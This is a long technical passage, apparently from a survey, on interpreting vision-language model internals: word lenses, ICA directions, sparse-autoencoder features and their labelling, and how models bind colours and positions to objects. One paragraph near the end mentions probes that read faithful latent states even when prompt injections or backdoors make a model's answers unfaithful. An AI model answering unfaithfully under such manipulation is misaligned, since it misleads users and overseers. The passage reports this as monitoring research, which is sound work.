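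A lens can return only descriptions that are on its list. Visual Genome's captions mostly name objects, and 45 to 50 per cent of the words LatentLens returned were nouns. Colour words were 5 to 6 per cent in early layers and about 3 per cent in later ones, while shape words and texture words were each below 1 per cent. The low figure for shape words does not show that visual tokens carry almost no information about shape, since the list limits what the lens can return. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the captions may partly explain the high share of nouns, and warn that the lens may work less well for specialised scientific images.

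The available words also determine how fine the distinctions can be. When Feucht and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-2B on a photograph with a mobile phone and a landline, the word "phone" highlighted both. A Chinese word for a mobile phone highlighted only the mobile, and another, mostly used for landlines, highlighted only the landline. Someone who tried only English might have thought that the model did not distinguish them.

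Longer captions give more detail, but LatentLens compares a visual token with the state at a single word, not with the whole caption. One patch matched the word "behind" in a caption about two people in matching aprons with a blue car parked behind them. That match gives no reason to think the patch's state represented aprons. Krojer and colleagues reviewed 50 cases that GPT-5 had accepted, and judged that the words before the matched word improved the description in 64 per cent and were misleading in 8 per cent. So if the state over our mug matches "mug" in "a chipped red mug", we can't yet say that it represents the mug as red, let alone chipped.

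The interpretability score is barely affected by this kind of detail. Using a random 1 per cent of the stored text states lowered the average score on three pairs only from 71.6 to 67.3 per cent. The descriptions became less precise, but the judge required only one related word. Trained describers, which learn to write sentences about internal states, do not depend on the fixed list, but they still need an independent check that their sentences are true of the model.

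### Structure without words

Some of what visual tokens carry may have no natural word. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, looked for it with *independent component analysis* (ICA). This method writes each state, after subtracting the average, as a sum

h ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_k a_k.

All tokens share the directions a₁ to a_k, but each token has its own scores s₁ to s_k. ICA finds directions that make the scores as statistically independent as possible. It uses no words, so researchers have to work out what a direction responds to by looking at the image regions with the highest scores.

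They used 740 photographs and 740 directions at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. A direction counted as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens covered the same kind of object, such as broccoli or zebras. It counted as position-selective if its top 100 tokens came from almost the same place in different images, with a spread smaller than the width of one token. A few directions also appeared to respond to colour, for example to black regions on different objects.

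In all three models, object-selective directions became less common between the early and middle layers. Position-selective directions became much more common in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL but stayed rarer in the other two models. A lens would have trouble showing position-selective directions, because hardly any captions describe something as in the upper left patch of an image, and no single vocabulary item means that.

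Kitano and colleagues caution that the directions are not unique and that the analysis doesn't show whether the model uses them. The general trends were similar across five random seeds and different numbers of directions, but individual directions may change from run to run. The judge problem also applies here, because the object labels come from annotations of the photographs. If the model represented some dogs as zebras, those tokens would make a "zebra" direction look less selective, even if the direction described the model's states perfectly.

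Position-selective directions may also just reflect how the model encodes position. If so, a blank patch in the upper left would activate the same direction as a mug there.

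## Sparse features and the labels given to them

Independent component analysis gives every state a score on every direction, so a full description of one visual token would have hundreds of entries. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) also represents a state as a sum of learned directions, called features, but it sets most of the scores to exactly zero. If only a few features are active over our mug, and each has a clear meaning, their names could briefly describe the state.

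Single neurons rarely respond to just one kind of thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) describes neurons in the image model CLIP that are active for things as different as mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks encode more properties than they have neurons by giving the properties overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover those directions, so they usually have many more features than the state has numbers.

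### From one visual token to a few features

An SAE has its own encoder and decoder, separate from the VLM's vision encoder. For a state h, they compute

a = σ(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n.

Here b is a learned offset, a_j is the activation of feature j, and d_j is that feature's direction. The function σ replaces negative scores with zero. Training adjusts the weights, the offset and the directions to reduce

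‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the state, and the second penalizes activity. *TopK* SAEs don't need the penalty because they keep only the K highest activations and set the rest to zero.

In a made-up example, a visual token has three numbers, h = (4, 3, 1.5), and an SAE has b = (1, 1, 1), five features and K = 2. Subtracting b from h leaves (3, 2, 0.5). For simplicity, the encoder scores each feature by the inner product of this remainder with the feature's direction.

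| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |

The reconstruction is b + 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (4, 3, 1). Its squared error is 0.25, compared with 13.25 for always returning b, so the two features remove 98 per cent of the error. If feature 1 responds to red things and feature 2 to mugs, we can describe the token as "red, mug". If feature 3 responds to glossy surfaces, this description omits the gloss. With a penalty instead of a fixed K, dropping feature 3 would add 0.25 to the error and reduce the penalty by 0.5λ, so the feature would be kept at λ = 0.1 but dropped at λ = 1.

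Real SAEs are far larger. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on language-model layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using image and text tokens together. Their standard SAE had 32 times as many features as the state has numbers, with 256 active for each token. Pach and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on a single vector from CLIP's vision encoder that summarises the whole image. A feature of that vector may show that CLIP encodes a mug somewhere in the photograph, but it can't support a specification about the visual tokens over the mug.

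### Giving a feature a name

An SAE outputs a number for each feature, and researchers have to name the features separately. They usually run many images through the model, collect the ones that activate a feature most, and ask a person or another model what those images have in common.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, did this for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, they took the five images with the highest average activation and blacked out the patches where the feature was inactive. They then gave the images to a much larger VLM, each with a question and answer about it.

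Liao, Yang and Wei labelled features in two steps. One model described the visible part of each image, and a second summarised the descriptions. At layer 5 this produced a label for 98.8 per cent of features, compared with 66.4 per cent when a single model did both steps at once. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the single model returned "no common characteristic", while the two-step method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

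A method that labels nearly every feature may still get some labels wrong. Someone who calls feature 2 "the mug feature" is usually making three claims that each need their own evidence: that it responds to one kind of image, that "mug" is the right name for that kind, and that the model uses the feature to represent mugs.

### Does it respond to one kind of image?

Researchers call a feature *monosemantic* if it responds to a single concept. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues measures how similar a feature's images are, giving more weight to the images that activate it strongly:

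MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m.

The sums cover all pairs of different images. Here a_n is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate vision encoder gives the two images. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put any rarely active feature near zero, so the reported scores must be weighted averages like this one.)

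Suppose a feature is fully active on two photographs of red mugs and half active on a photograph of a zebra. The two mug photographs have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the zebra. The score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. Without the zebra it would be 0.8.

With DINOv2 as the separate encoder, the neurons in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01 on average. The features of an SAE four times as wide as that layer averaged 0.23, and the best scored 0.89. The best features of the largest SAEs scored 1.00, which requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings. Those features may respond to near-duplicate photographs rather than to a concept.

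Pach and colleagues also showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was about 56 per cent, close to chance.

The score depends heavily on which encoder compares the images. The same original neurons averaged 0.48 with CLIP and 0.01 with DINOv2. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026), this is because CLIP's vectors for different images all point in roughly similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3. The paper proposes a score that needs no outside encoder and measures how many other SAE features are shared by the images that activate a feature.

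At layer 15, Liao, Yang and Wei found an average similarity score of 0.492 for the image regions that activated a feature and 0.869 for the text that activated it. They conclude that SAEs find it harder to learn monosemantic features for vision. Their examples give this some support, such as a feature for a park bench that was also active on grass. But the encoder they used may give short pieces of text more similar vectors than image regions, regardless of the feature. Scoring random pairs of images and random pairs of texts would show how much of the gap comes from the features.

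To improve the visual features, they grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another into regions. They then penalised features for being active in several regions and encouraged patches in the same region to share features. The scores rose to 0.518 for vision and 0.881 for language.

These averages cover only the features that respond to both images and text. Among features that respond only to images, the score fell from 0.479 to 0.441, and their share of all labelled features grew from 27 to 58 per cent. Weighted by group size, the average vision score across both groups fell from about 0.49 to 0.47. So the new method made some features more monosemantic, but it doesn't seem to have done so for visual features overall.

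In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, distinguishes a trained SAE from an untrained one. The average barely distinguished them, and random activations scored about as well. A good average is therefore little evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Pach and colleagues designed the score for single features, so this result is not a reason to avoid using it to compare two features.

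### Is the label right?

A feature that responds equally to red mugs and red jars could have a high monosemanticity score because the two look alike, but labeling it "red mug" would still be a mistake. To find such mistakes, researchers have to use the label to predict something about images that weren't used to choose it.

Lanza and colleagues tested their labels by using CLIP to find which of all the labels best fitted a feature's images. The feature's own label ranked first 45 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier method. However, the labels had been derived from these same images. The new method also labelled far fewer features, so each label was compared with fewer others.

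Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used new images. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a VLM describe every square. Then, for each feature:

1. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five of the feature's top ten images and proposed a label.
2. Given only the label and the descriptions, it predicted the activation in every square of the other five top images and five random ones.
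3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Researchers tested 27 SAEs on states from three vision encoders. The SAEs reconstructed the states well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99, but their average label scores were low, from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, one SAE's score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score does depend on the descriptions. People who tried the same task on two features, one for branches and one for water, did worse than the language model.

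A feature can score low because of how the descriptions were produced. The VLM was prompted to describe only textures, shapes and colours in close-ups of single squares. A feature for mugs could score poorly because a description of a patch of red glaze wouldn't mention a mug.

Across the 27 SAEs, label scores did not correlate with monosemanticity scores. This is only weak evidence that the two measure different things, because Chiaburu and colleagues used the version of the monosemanticity score that divides by the number of pairs. That version mostly reflects how often a feature is active.

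Klotz and colleagues started from labels that people had already given to images. One dataset had labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other had labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. For each labeled concept, they looked for features that were active on the images with that concept, and measured the match with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if a feature is active on 60 photographs, 45 of which show a mug, and the dataset has 90 photographs of mugs, the feature's precision is 45/60, its recall is 45/90, and its F1 score is 0.6.

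Single features often matched only part of a concept, so the evaluation also used small groups of features, counting the concept as present if any feature in the group was active. In one test that allowed up to 20 features per group, half the bird attributes needed five or fewer. A 2,048-feature SAE trained on the photographs of everyday objects had an average F1 score 0.40 higher than that of an untrained SAE. On the bird attributes, every SAE did much worse than linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the vectors contained information about these attributes that no small group of features captured.

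These results measure how well the features cover a list of concepts, not what share of the features are meaningful. A feature that matches nothing on the list may respond to a background, a texture or something else nobody annotated.

A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. The feature that best matched "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, and one of them showed no ball. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a street scene with and without an umbrella. A feature that responds to umbrellas should switch off when the umbrella is removed, but it should stay on if it responds to rainy streets instead. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes.

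Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to these edits, probably because more features produce more accidental matches. Features matched to unedited things also changed in 12 per cent of cases for everyday scenes and 21 per cent for birds. The researchers recommend SAEs of moderate size.

The same test would work for our mug. If we remove the mug from the photograph and leave the bowl, the table and a plate of toast, a feature that stays active was probably responding to the breakfast scene rather than the mug.

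### What the top images hide

The images that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of all the images that activate it. Suppose a feature's top 16 images all show red mugs, but it also responds at half strength to red jars, fire hydrants and tomatoes. A labeller who sees only the top images will write "red mug", when "red, especially mugs" would be more accurate.

Selecting images carefully for labelling can hide some of what a feature responds to. Liao, Yang and Wei rank images by multiplying the feature's activation by how well the active patches fit a single coherent region. Of the three images they show for a feature they call "rice", the one with the strongest activation shows a shelf whose background is similar in colour to rice. Their method ranks it low because the active patches are scattered. This makes the labeller more likely to write "rice" and miss that the feature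 also responds to shelves.

One solution is to show the labeller images from more of the feature's activation range. *One-Step is Enough* (2024), a study of an image generator, gives the labelling model some unrelated images, followed by nine images in order of increasing activation. Chiaburu and colleagues include random images in their test, but most features are inactive on most images, so random images rarely show a feature at half strength. A better test would sample images evenly across the range of activations.

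Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, fix a vocabulary of concepts first and then describe each image with a few of them. They do this because labelling features afterwards can produce labels that are too simple or too broad. Their method removes the guesswork about names, but it can't describe anything missing from the vocabulary.

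A label can also be too specific or too general. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which is possible because each direction has as many numbers as a state. If the first SAE has features for "truck" and "jeep", the second can learn one for "vehicle" that covers both. They apply the method to Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA, and report more coherent groups of concepts than other SAEs produce. For the mug, this could show whether the direction is grouped with those for other drinking vessels or with those for other red things. But similar directions only suggest a shared meaning, so the more general label also needs testing on new images.

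### Which things the model would wrongly count as mugs

Even a label that predicts activations well doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If feature 2 is active for nearly all mugs and also for a few jars, we can't tell from its activations alone whether it misrepresents the jars as mugs or correctly represents them as "mug or jar".

The usual tests count every activation that a label doesn't predict against the label. For example, given the label "mug", the language model in Chiaburu and colleagues' test would predict no activation for a jar. If the feature is active, the label's score goes down, even if the VLM has mistaken the jar for a mug and the label is correct. Tests against annotated concepts are also biased towards what the photograph shows rather than what the VLM represents, as were GPT-5's judgements of the words from lenses.

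We can reduce the problem by recording the exceptions along with the name. "Active for mugs of any colour, active at half strength for jars with handles, inactive for bowls" is much more specific than "mug", and each part is easy to test. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats features as hypotheses that need controlled experiments. To decide whether an exception is an error, we still need evidence of how the model uses the state.

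### Does the model use the feature?

The SAE, not the VLM, computes a feature's activation, and researchers attach the SAE only after the VLM is trained. A feature could therefore respond only to mugs and have the right label even if no later layer of the VLM uses the feature's direction.

Training an SAE also doesn't guarantee that it finds the directions the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the states, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

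*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this concern, reporting that features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the states and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually, and often reflect a small set of dimensions that every run finds but divides up differently. For example, two SAEs might both find the plane containing a model's states for red, orange and brown, but represent it with different directions. A specification would then be safer if it named the plane or used only features found in several runs.

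Reconstruction also leaves something out. Pach and colleagues varied the number of active features in SAEs on CLIP's last layer:

| Active features (K) | R² of reconstruction | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.07 |

The features that were easiest to name left out most of the state. Liao, Yang and Wei explained over 99 per cent of the variance, but they used about 200 or more active features per token, which makes for a long description. Even 1 per cent of the variance could include what determines an answer, since a small difference in a state can have a large effect on a later layer. One check is to replace the states with their reconstructions and see whether the model still gives the same answers.

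The most direct evidence that a model uses a feature comes from changing the feature and observing the output. When Pach and colleagues raised the activation of a "pencil" feature in LLaVA's vision encoder, the model's love poem turned into a text about pencils. But such changes can be far outside the feature's normal range. Lanza and colleagues set features to about 20 times the average activation. A feature that affects the output at that strength may have no effect at the level an ordinary photograph produces.

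## Which property belongs to which object, and where

A photograph of a red mug and a blue bowl differs from one of a blue mug and a red bowl only in binding, meaning which color belongs to which object. Some internal states carry no information about that difference, and a description of such a state shouldn't say which object is which color.

### Why adding features loses the pairing

Suppose a model gave each feature a vector and represented a scene by adding the vectors up. With the made-up vectors red = (3, 0), blue = (0, 1), mug = (1, 1) and bowl = (0, 2), the two scenes would come out as

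red mug, blue bowl: (3, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, 1) + (0, 2) = (4, 4)

blue mug, red bowl: (0, 1) + (1, 1) + (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (4, 4).

The totals match because the order of addition doesn't matter, and longer vectors wouldn't change this. No decoder could use the total to tell the two scenes apart. Adding tags isn't enough by itself either. If we add a tag t₁ to the vectors for the mug and its colour, and t₂ to those for the bowl and its colour, the total is (4, 4) + 2t₁ + 2t₂ in both scenes.

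A model can avoid the problem by keeping each object's vector at a separate position, as visual tokens allow. The token over the mug would be red + mug = (4, 1) in one scene and blue + mug = (1, 2) in the other. Alternatively, a model could have a separate direction for each combination, such as one for "red mug" that is unrelated to the directions for "red" and "mug". Researchers call this a *conjunctive* code, and the additive kind a *compositional* code. For eight colours and eight shapes, a conjunctive code needs 64 directions, compared with 16 for a compositional one. A model with a purely conjunctive code also couldn't apply what it had learned about red mugs to red bowls.

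Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a compositional or a conjunctive code for colour and letter shape. They compared the model's internal states for images of single coloured letters. Under a compositional code, the state for a red L should be partly similar to those for a red T and a green L, while under a conjunctive code it should not. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. In a model like this, binding probably depends on tracking which features are at which positions.

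### Measuring binding in bits

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines how much information a state carries about the pairing of features. It describes each scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F records which features are present, and the object code O records which objects, or particular combinations of features, are present. Our example has four possible objects: red mug, blue mug, red bowl and blue bowl. O is (1, 0, 0, 1) for the original photograph and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the one with the colours exchanged, but F is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both because each contains red, blue, a mug and a bowl.

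The binding information in a state Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

and the part of it that features can't explain is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

If the two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is one bit, and knowing the features doesn't reduce it. The summed state (4, 4) contains none of that information, but two separate tokens can contain all of it.

Huang and colleagues then generated images, each containing 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, which made H(O) 39.9 bits. They trained probes on the last layer of DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder, to predict which objects were present, and used the probes' losses to estimate H(O | Z). Some probes received only the encoder's summary token, a single vector for the whole image. Another received the vectors for all the patches and learned which to attend to.

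| State | Probe | Binding information | Share recovered beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits | 94.1% |

The 5.7 bits recovered by the linear probe were almost entirely about which colours and shapes were in the image, so a test of a "red mug" probe needs photographs of blue mugs next to red bowls. Quadratic probes, which multiply entries of the vector together, recovered much more. A restricted version, which scored each object by combining one projection for its colour with one for its shape, recovered only 2.4 bits less than the full quadratic probe.

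As with Harding's probes, the figures in bits are best read as minimums. The percentages, however, could be too high or too low because they are calculated by subtracting one estimate from another.

Averaging the patch vectors can destroy almost all the binding information. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, trained probes on the encoder SigLIP to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. Each test image had a partner in which the target had swapped its colour, shape or both with another object, so the mix of colours and shapes stayed the same. A probe was correct only if it got both images right, which guessing would achieve 2.8 per cent of the time. A probe on the average of all 729 patch vectors scored 3.5 per cent. One that learned which patches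 to weight most heavily scored 93.5 per cent, and one that received the target's location scored 99.3 per cent.

Averaging explains much of this. If an edit changes M of N patch vectors, the average of all N moves only M/N as far as the changed vectors do. Recolouring our mug would directly affect about 20 of 256 image positions, so the average would move about 8 per cent as far. If the mug and bowl exchanged colours, the two changes could also cancel in the average.

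Accuracy was much lower on natural photographs than on synthetic images. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one image, such as the animal above and the animal below, and counted a pair only if both answers were right. The averaged vector gave 4.3 per cent, weighting guided by the question gave 17.0, and supplying the location gave 33.0. Noisy labels and objects with several colours may partly explain why even the best score was low. But the three methods ranked in the same order as on the synthetic images, so when a binding probe fails on a pooled vector, this is weak evidence that the patch vectors lack the pairing.

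### How the model gets to the right object

Separate positions help only if later layers can get information from the right one. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. The model saw images of coloured shapes with a caption that described all the objects but one, and had to describe the remaining object. The state at the last prompt position first reflected that object's location, most clearly around layer 19. It reflected the object's colour and shape clearly only in later layers, from about 23 to 27.

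Assouel and colleagues call the location code a *position ID*. It is content-independent, meaning that it marks a place in the image whatever object is there. Two groups of attention heads work with it:

1. *Position ID heads*, mostly in layers 18 to 21, compute the position ID of the object to describe next. They attend mainly to the caption's description of the previous object.
2. *Feature retrieval heads*, mostly in layers 21 to 27, use the ID to attend to the image tokens at that place and retrieve the object's features.

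The researchers found these heads using activation patching, which replaces part of one run's internal state with that of another run. Suppose the caption for our photograph begins "This is an image with a blue bowl and a", so the next word should be "red". We run the model again on a photograph in which the mug and bowl have swapped places, and copy the output of some heads at the last position into the original run. If those heads carry the mug's colour, the answer will still be "red". If they carry its location, the model will use the colour at the mug's new location, which is where the bowl stands in the original photograph, so the answer will shift towards "blue". In the researchers' version with coloured shapes, patching the position ID heads shifted the output towards the colour at the other location.

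They also edited the position IDs directly. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. For two places A and B in the image, the researchers computed

D = average of (key at B − key at A)

over many images, so that differences due to particular colours and shapes would tend to cancel. They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. In images of four shapes, this made the model name the other object's colour with 93 to 99 per cent effectiveness, depending on the pair of places, when they edited layers 21 to 28. Editing only the layers before 21 had much less effect.

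This is strong evidence that the model uses location to look up features, but it comes from one model and simple grids. Text-only language models have a similar mechanism, in which the tokens for a thing and its attribute share a tag called a binding ID. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) used synthetic images of 3D objects and found that VLMs give an object's image tokens and the words that refer to it a shared binding ID. Language models can also bind by content rather than order, and *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images moves a language model away from purely positional binding. Position IDs may therefore be only one of several binding mechanisms in a VLM.

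### Where "left" comes from

The experiments with position IDs don't show whether the vision encoder or the language model produces the location information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in five models: Qwen2-VL at 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral-12B. Most of the images showed three items in a row or column, such as coloured squares, and the models had to say which item was on a given side of the middle one.

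Their main experiment can be illustrated with a second photograph, in which the mug stands to the right of the bowl. The vertical strip of visual tokens that contains the mug in this photograph replaces the strip that contains the mug in the original, and the bowl's strip is replaced in the same way. Each object keeps its original place in the grid, but its tokens now come from an image with the opposite arrangement. If the model relied only on where tokens are in the grid, its answer would stay the same. If it relies on position information that the encoder put into the tokens, it should now answer as though the mug were on the right.

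In Qwen2-VL-7B, the strip swap switched the answer to the square on the other side, whether it was applied to the visual tokens at the language model's input or at any layer up to about 24. Swapping only the tokens over the squares, without the background above and below them, didn't reliably change the answer. Cui and colleagues used 100 pairs of images for each setting and direction, and found similar results with shapes, pictures of objects and composite photographs.

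The strips were four tokens wide in a grid of 12, so swapping two of them replaced about two thirds of the image, which could have many effects. In Gemma 3, the strips were only three tokens wide in a grid of 16, and the horizontal swap still worked, but the vertical one didn't.

Similarly, linear probes trained to classify tokens over objects as left, middle or right gave the same labels to background tokens in the same columns, forming vertical strips. Some of this must come from the tokens' own coordinates. Gemma's encoder adds position codes to the patches at its input, and the strips were present before any attention layer, when a background patch could not yet carry information about an object elsewhere in the image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the strips emerged over the encoder's first five to ten layers.

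To remove the encoder's information about order, the researchers then replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those from a blank image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent on squares and to 43 per cent on pictures of objects, where guessing would give 33. Swapping only the squares' tokens at layers between 11 and 20 now changed the answer. The language model had apparently derived an order itself, presumably from the tokens' places in the grid. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source of information about order and the language model is a backup.

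Two models differed from this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the strip swap had no effect at the input but worked from layer 1 onwards. This fits the model's design, which adds more of the encoder's features in the first few layers. Pixtral seemed to get little information about order from its encoder. The swap worked only in layers 8 to 17, where the language model forms its own order, and Pixtral answered only 55 per cent of the questions about squares correctly, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for the other four models.

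The encoder's signal might also mean "on the left side of the picture" rather than "left of the bowl". To distinguish these meanings, Cui and colleagues shifted the whole row of squares so that the same place in the image held the last square in one layout and the first in the other. When they pasted strips between the two layouts, the model gave substantial probability both to the answer that fitted absolute position and to the one that fitted order. When they removed the encoder's information, the language model's own signal led almost only to answers that fitted order.

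For our photograph, the encoder may therefore supply a mixture of "the mug is at this place in the image" and "the mug comes first". With only two objects in a row, coming first means being left of the other. But a content specification that assigns "left of the bowl" to the tokens over the mug may be wrong about which tokens carry that information, because in most of these models the answer also depended on tokens over the bare table.

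### From pairings to propositions

Most of these experiments test one colour or one relation at a time. For a record like Chalmers's thought log, we would want a method that outputs whole propositions, such as "the mug is red" and "the mug is left of the bowl".

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a method for text. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Probes first identify what each token contributes, such as a name or an occupation. The method then compares the tokens within a *binding subspace*, a set of directions along which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist", and joins the tokens that match.

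The method composes propositions from parts, so it doesn't need a classifier for each one. With 50 names and 50 occupations, there are 2,500 possible propositions about who does what, but the probes only have to recognise 100 items. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests with prompt injections, backdoors and gender bias, the models' answers were unfaithful to the text, but the decoded propositions remained faithful. The method requires a fixed list of predicates and properties. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work, also on text.

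Nobody appears to have built propositional probes for visual tokens. The closest work is Saravanan and colleagues' finding that image tokens and words share binding IDs. An image version could probe each token for colour and kind of object, then use a binding subspace to match colours to objects. For a picture of a red mug and a blue bowl, it could return Colour(mug, red) and Colour(bowl, blue).

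This would be harder than with text. "Greg" is one or two tokens, but the mug covers about twenty, and the method would have to group them before decoding anything about the mug as a single object. It would also have to get the order of a relation's arguments right, because LeftOf(mug, bowl) and LeftOf(bowl, mug) contain the same parts. And it would have to read LeftOf from the model's states rather than infer it from the tokens' columns. If the strip swap reverses the decoded proposition along with the model's answer, the method is more likely to be reading something the model uses.

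### What a binding error shows

VLMs often assign a property to the wrong object. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images with rows of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars or cups, and asked seven models 9,580 questions about them. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the colour or position of another object in the row in 5.8 per cent of its answers, the lowest rate, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in 34.0 per cent, the highest.

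About 80 per cent of these errors involved a neighbouring object, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of competition between neighbours. In a row of n objects, though, an error that picked one of the others at random would pick a neighbour 2/n of the time on average, which is 67 per cent for a row of three. Most of the rows had three objects, and the chance rate across the whole dataset is about 60 per cent. Neighbours do seem to cause extra confusion, but much less than the 80 per cent suggests.

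Suppose a VLM is given our photograph and wrongly answers that the mug is blue. Its visual tokens may bind blue to the mug, and so misrepresent the scene. They may instead represent red, blue, mug and bowl without any pairing, so that later layers must assign the colours without that information. Such a state is indeterminate but not false, because the photograph does contain something red, something blue, a mug and a bowl. Or the tokens may pair the colours and objects correctly, but the model retrieves the colour from the wrong place.

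These explanations predict different results on the photographs the model gets wrong. If the tokens misrepresent the mug, a decoder that reads the pairing correctly on other photographs should return "blue mug" on these, and the model should tend to make the same mistake on other questions about the mug's colour. If the pairing is missing, no decoder should do better than guessing. If the pairing is present but the model fails to retrieve it, a decoder should return "red mug", and directing the model to the mug's location should correct the answer.

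Assouel and colleagues tried something close to this last test. Qwen2-VL-7B makes more binding errors when objects share colours and shapes, and its position IDs are weaker in those images. They replaced the last position's state at layer 18 with an average state from images where the objects were easier to tell apart and the missing object was in the same place.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | After the replacement |
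|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It left the visual tokens unchanged, so in the cases it corrected, the right features must still have been available in those tokens. This suggests that the model had failed to retrieve them. But the new state also contained information about where to look, so the experiment doesn't show that weak position IDs caused all of those errors. An average state from the harder images, matched for location in the same way, would be a useful control. Any of the three explanations could account for the other half of the lost accuracy.

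Cui and colleagues corrected errors on natural photographs by adding the position directions from their probes to every visual token. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders. When they chose the best strength of the added direction for each question, accuracy rose from 60 to 82 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53 to 72 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Random directions corrected far fewer errors. But choosing the strength this way requires knowing the right answer. With one fixed strength for all 440 questions, Qwen2-VL-2B reached 71 per cent, while Gemma improved by only one percentage point because the change made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

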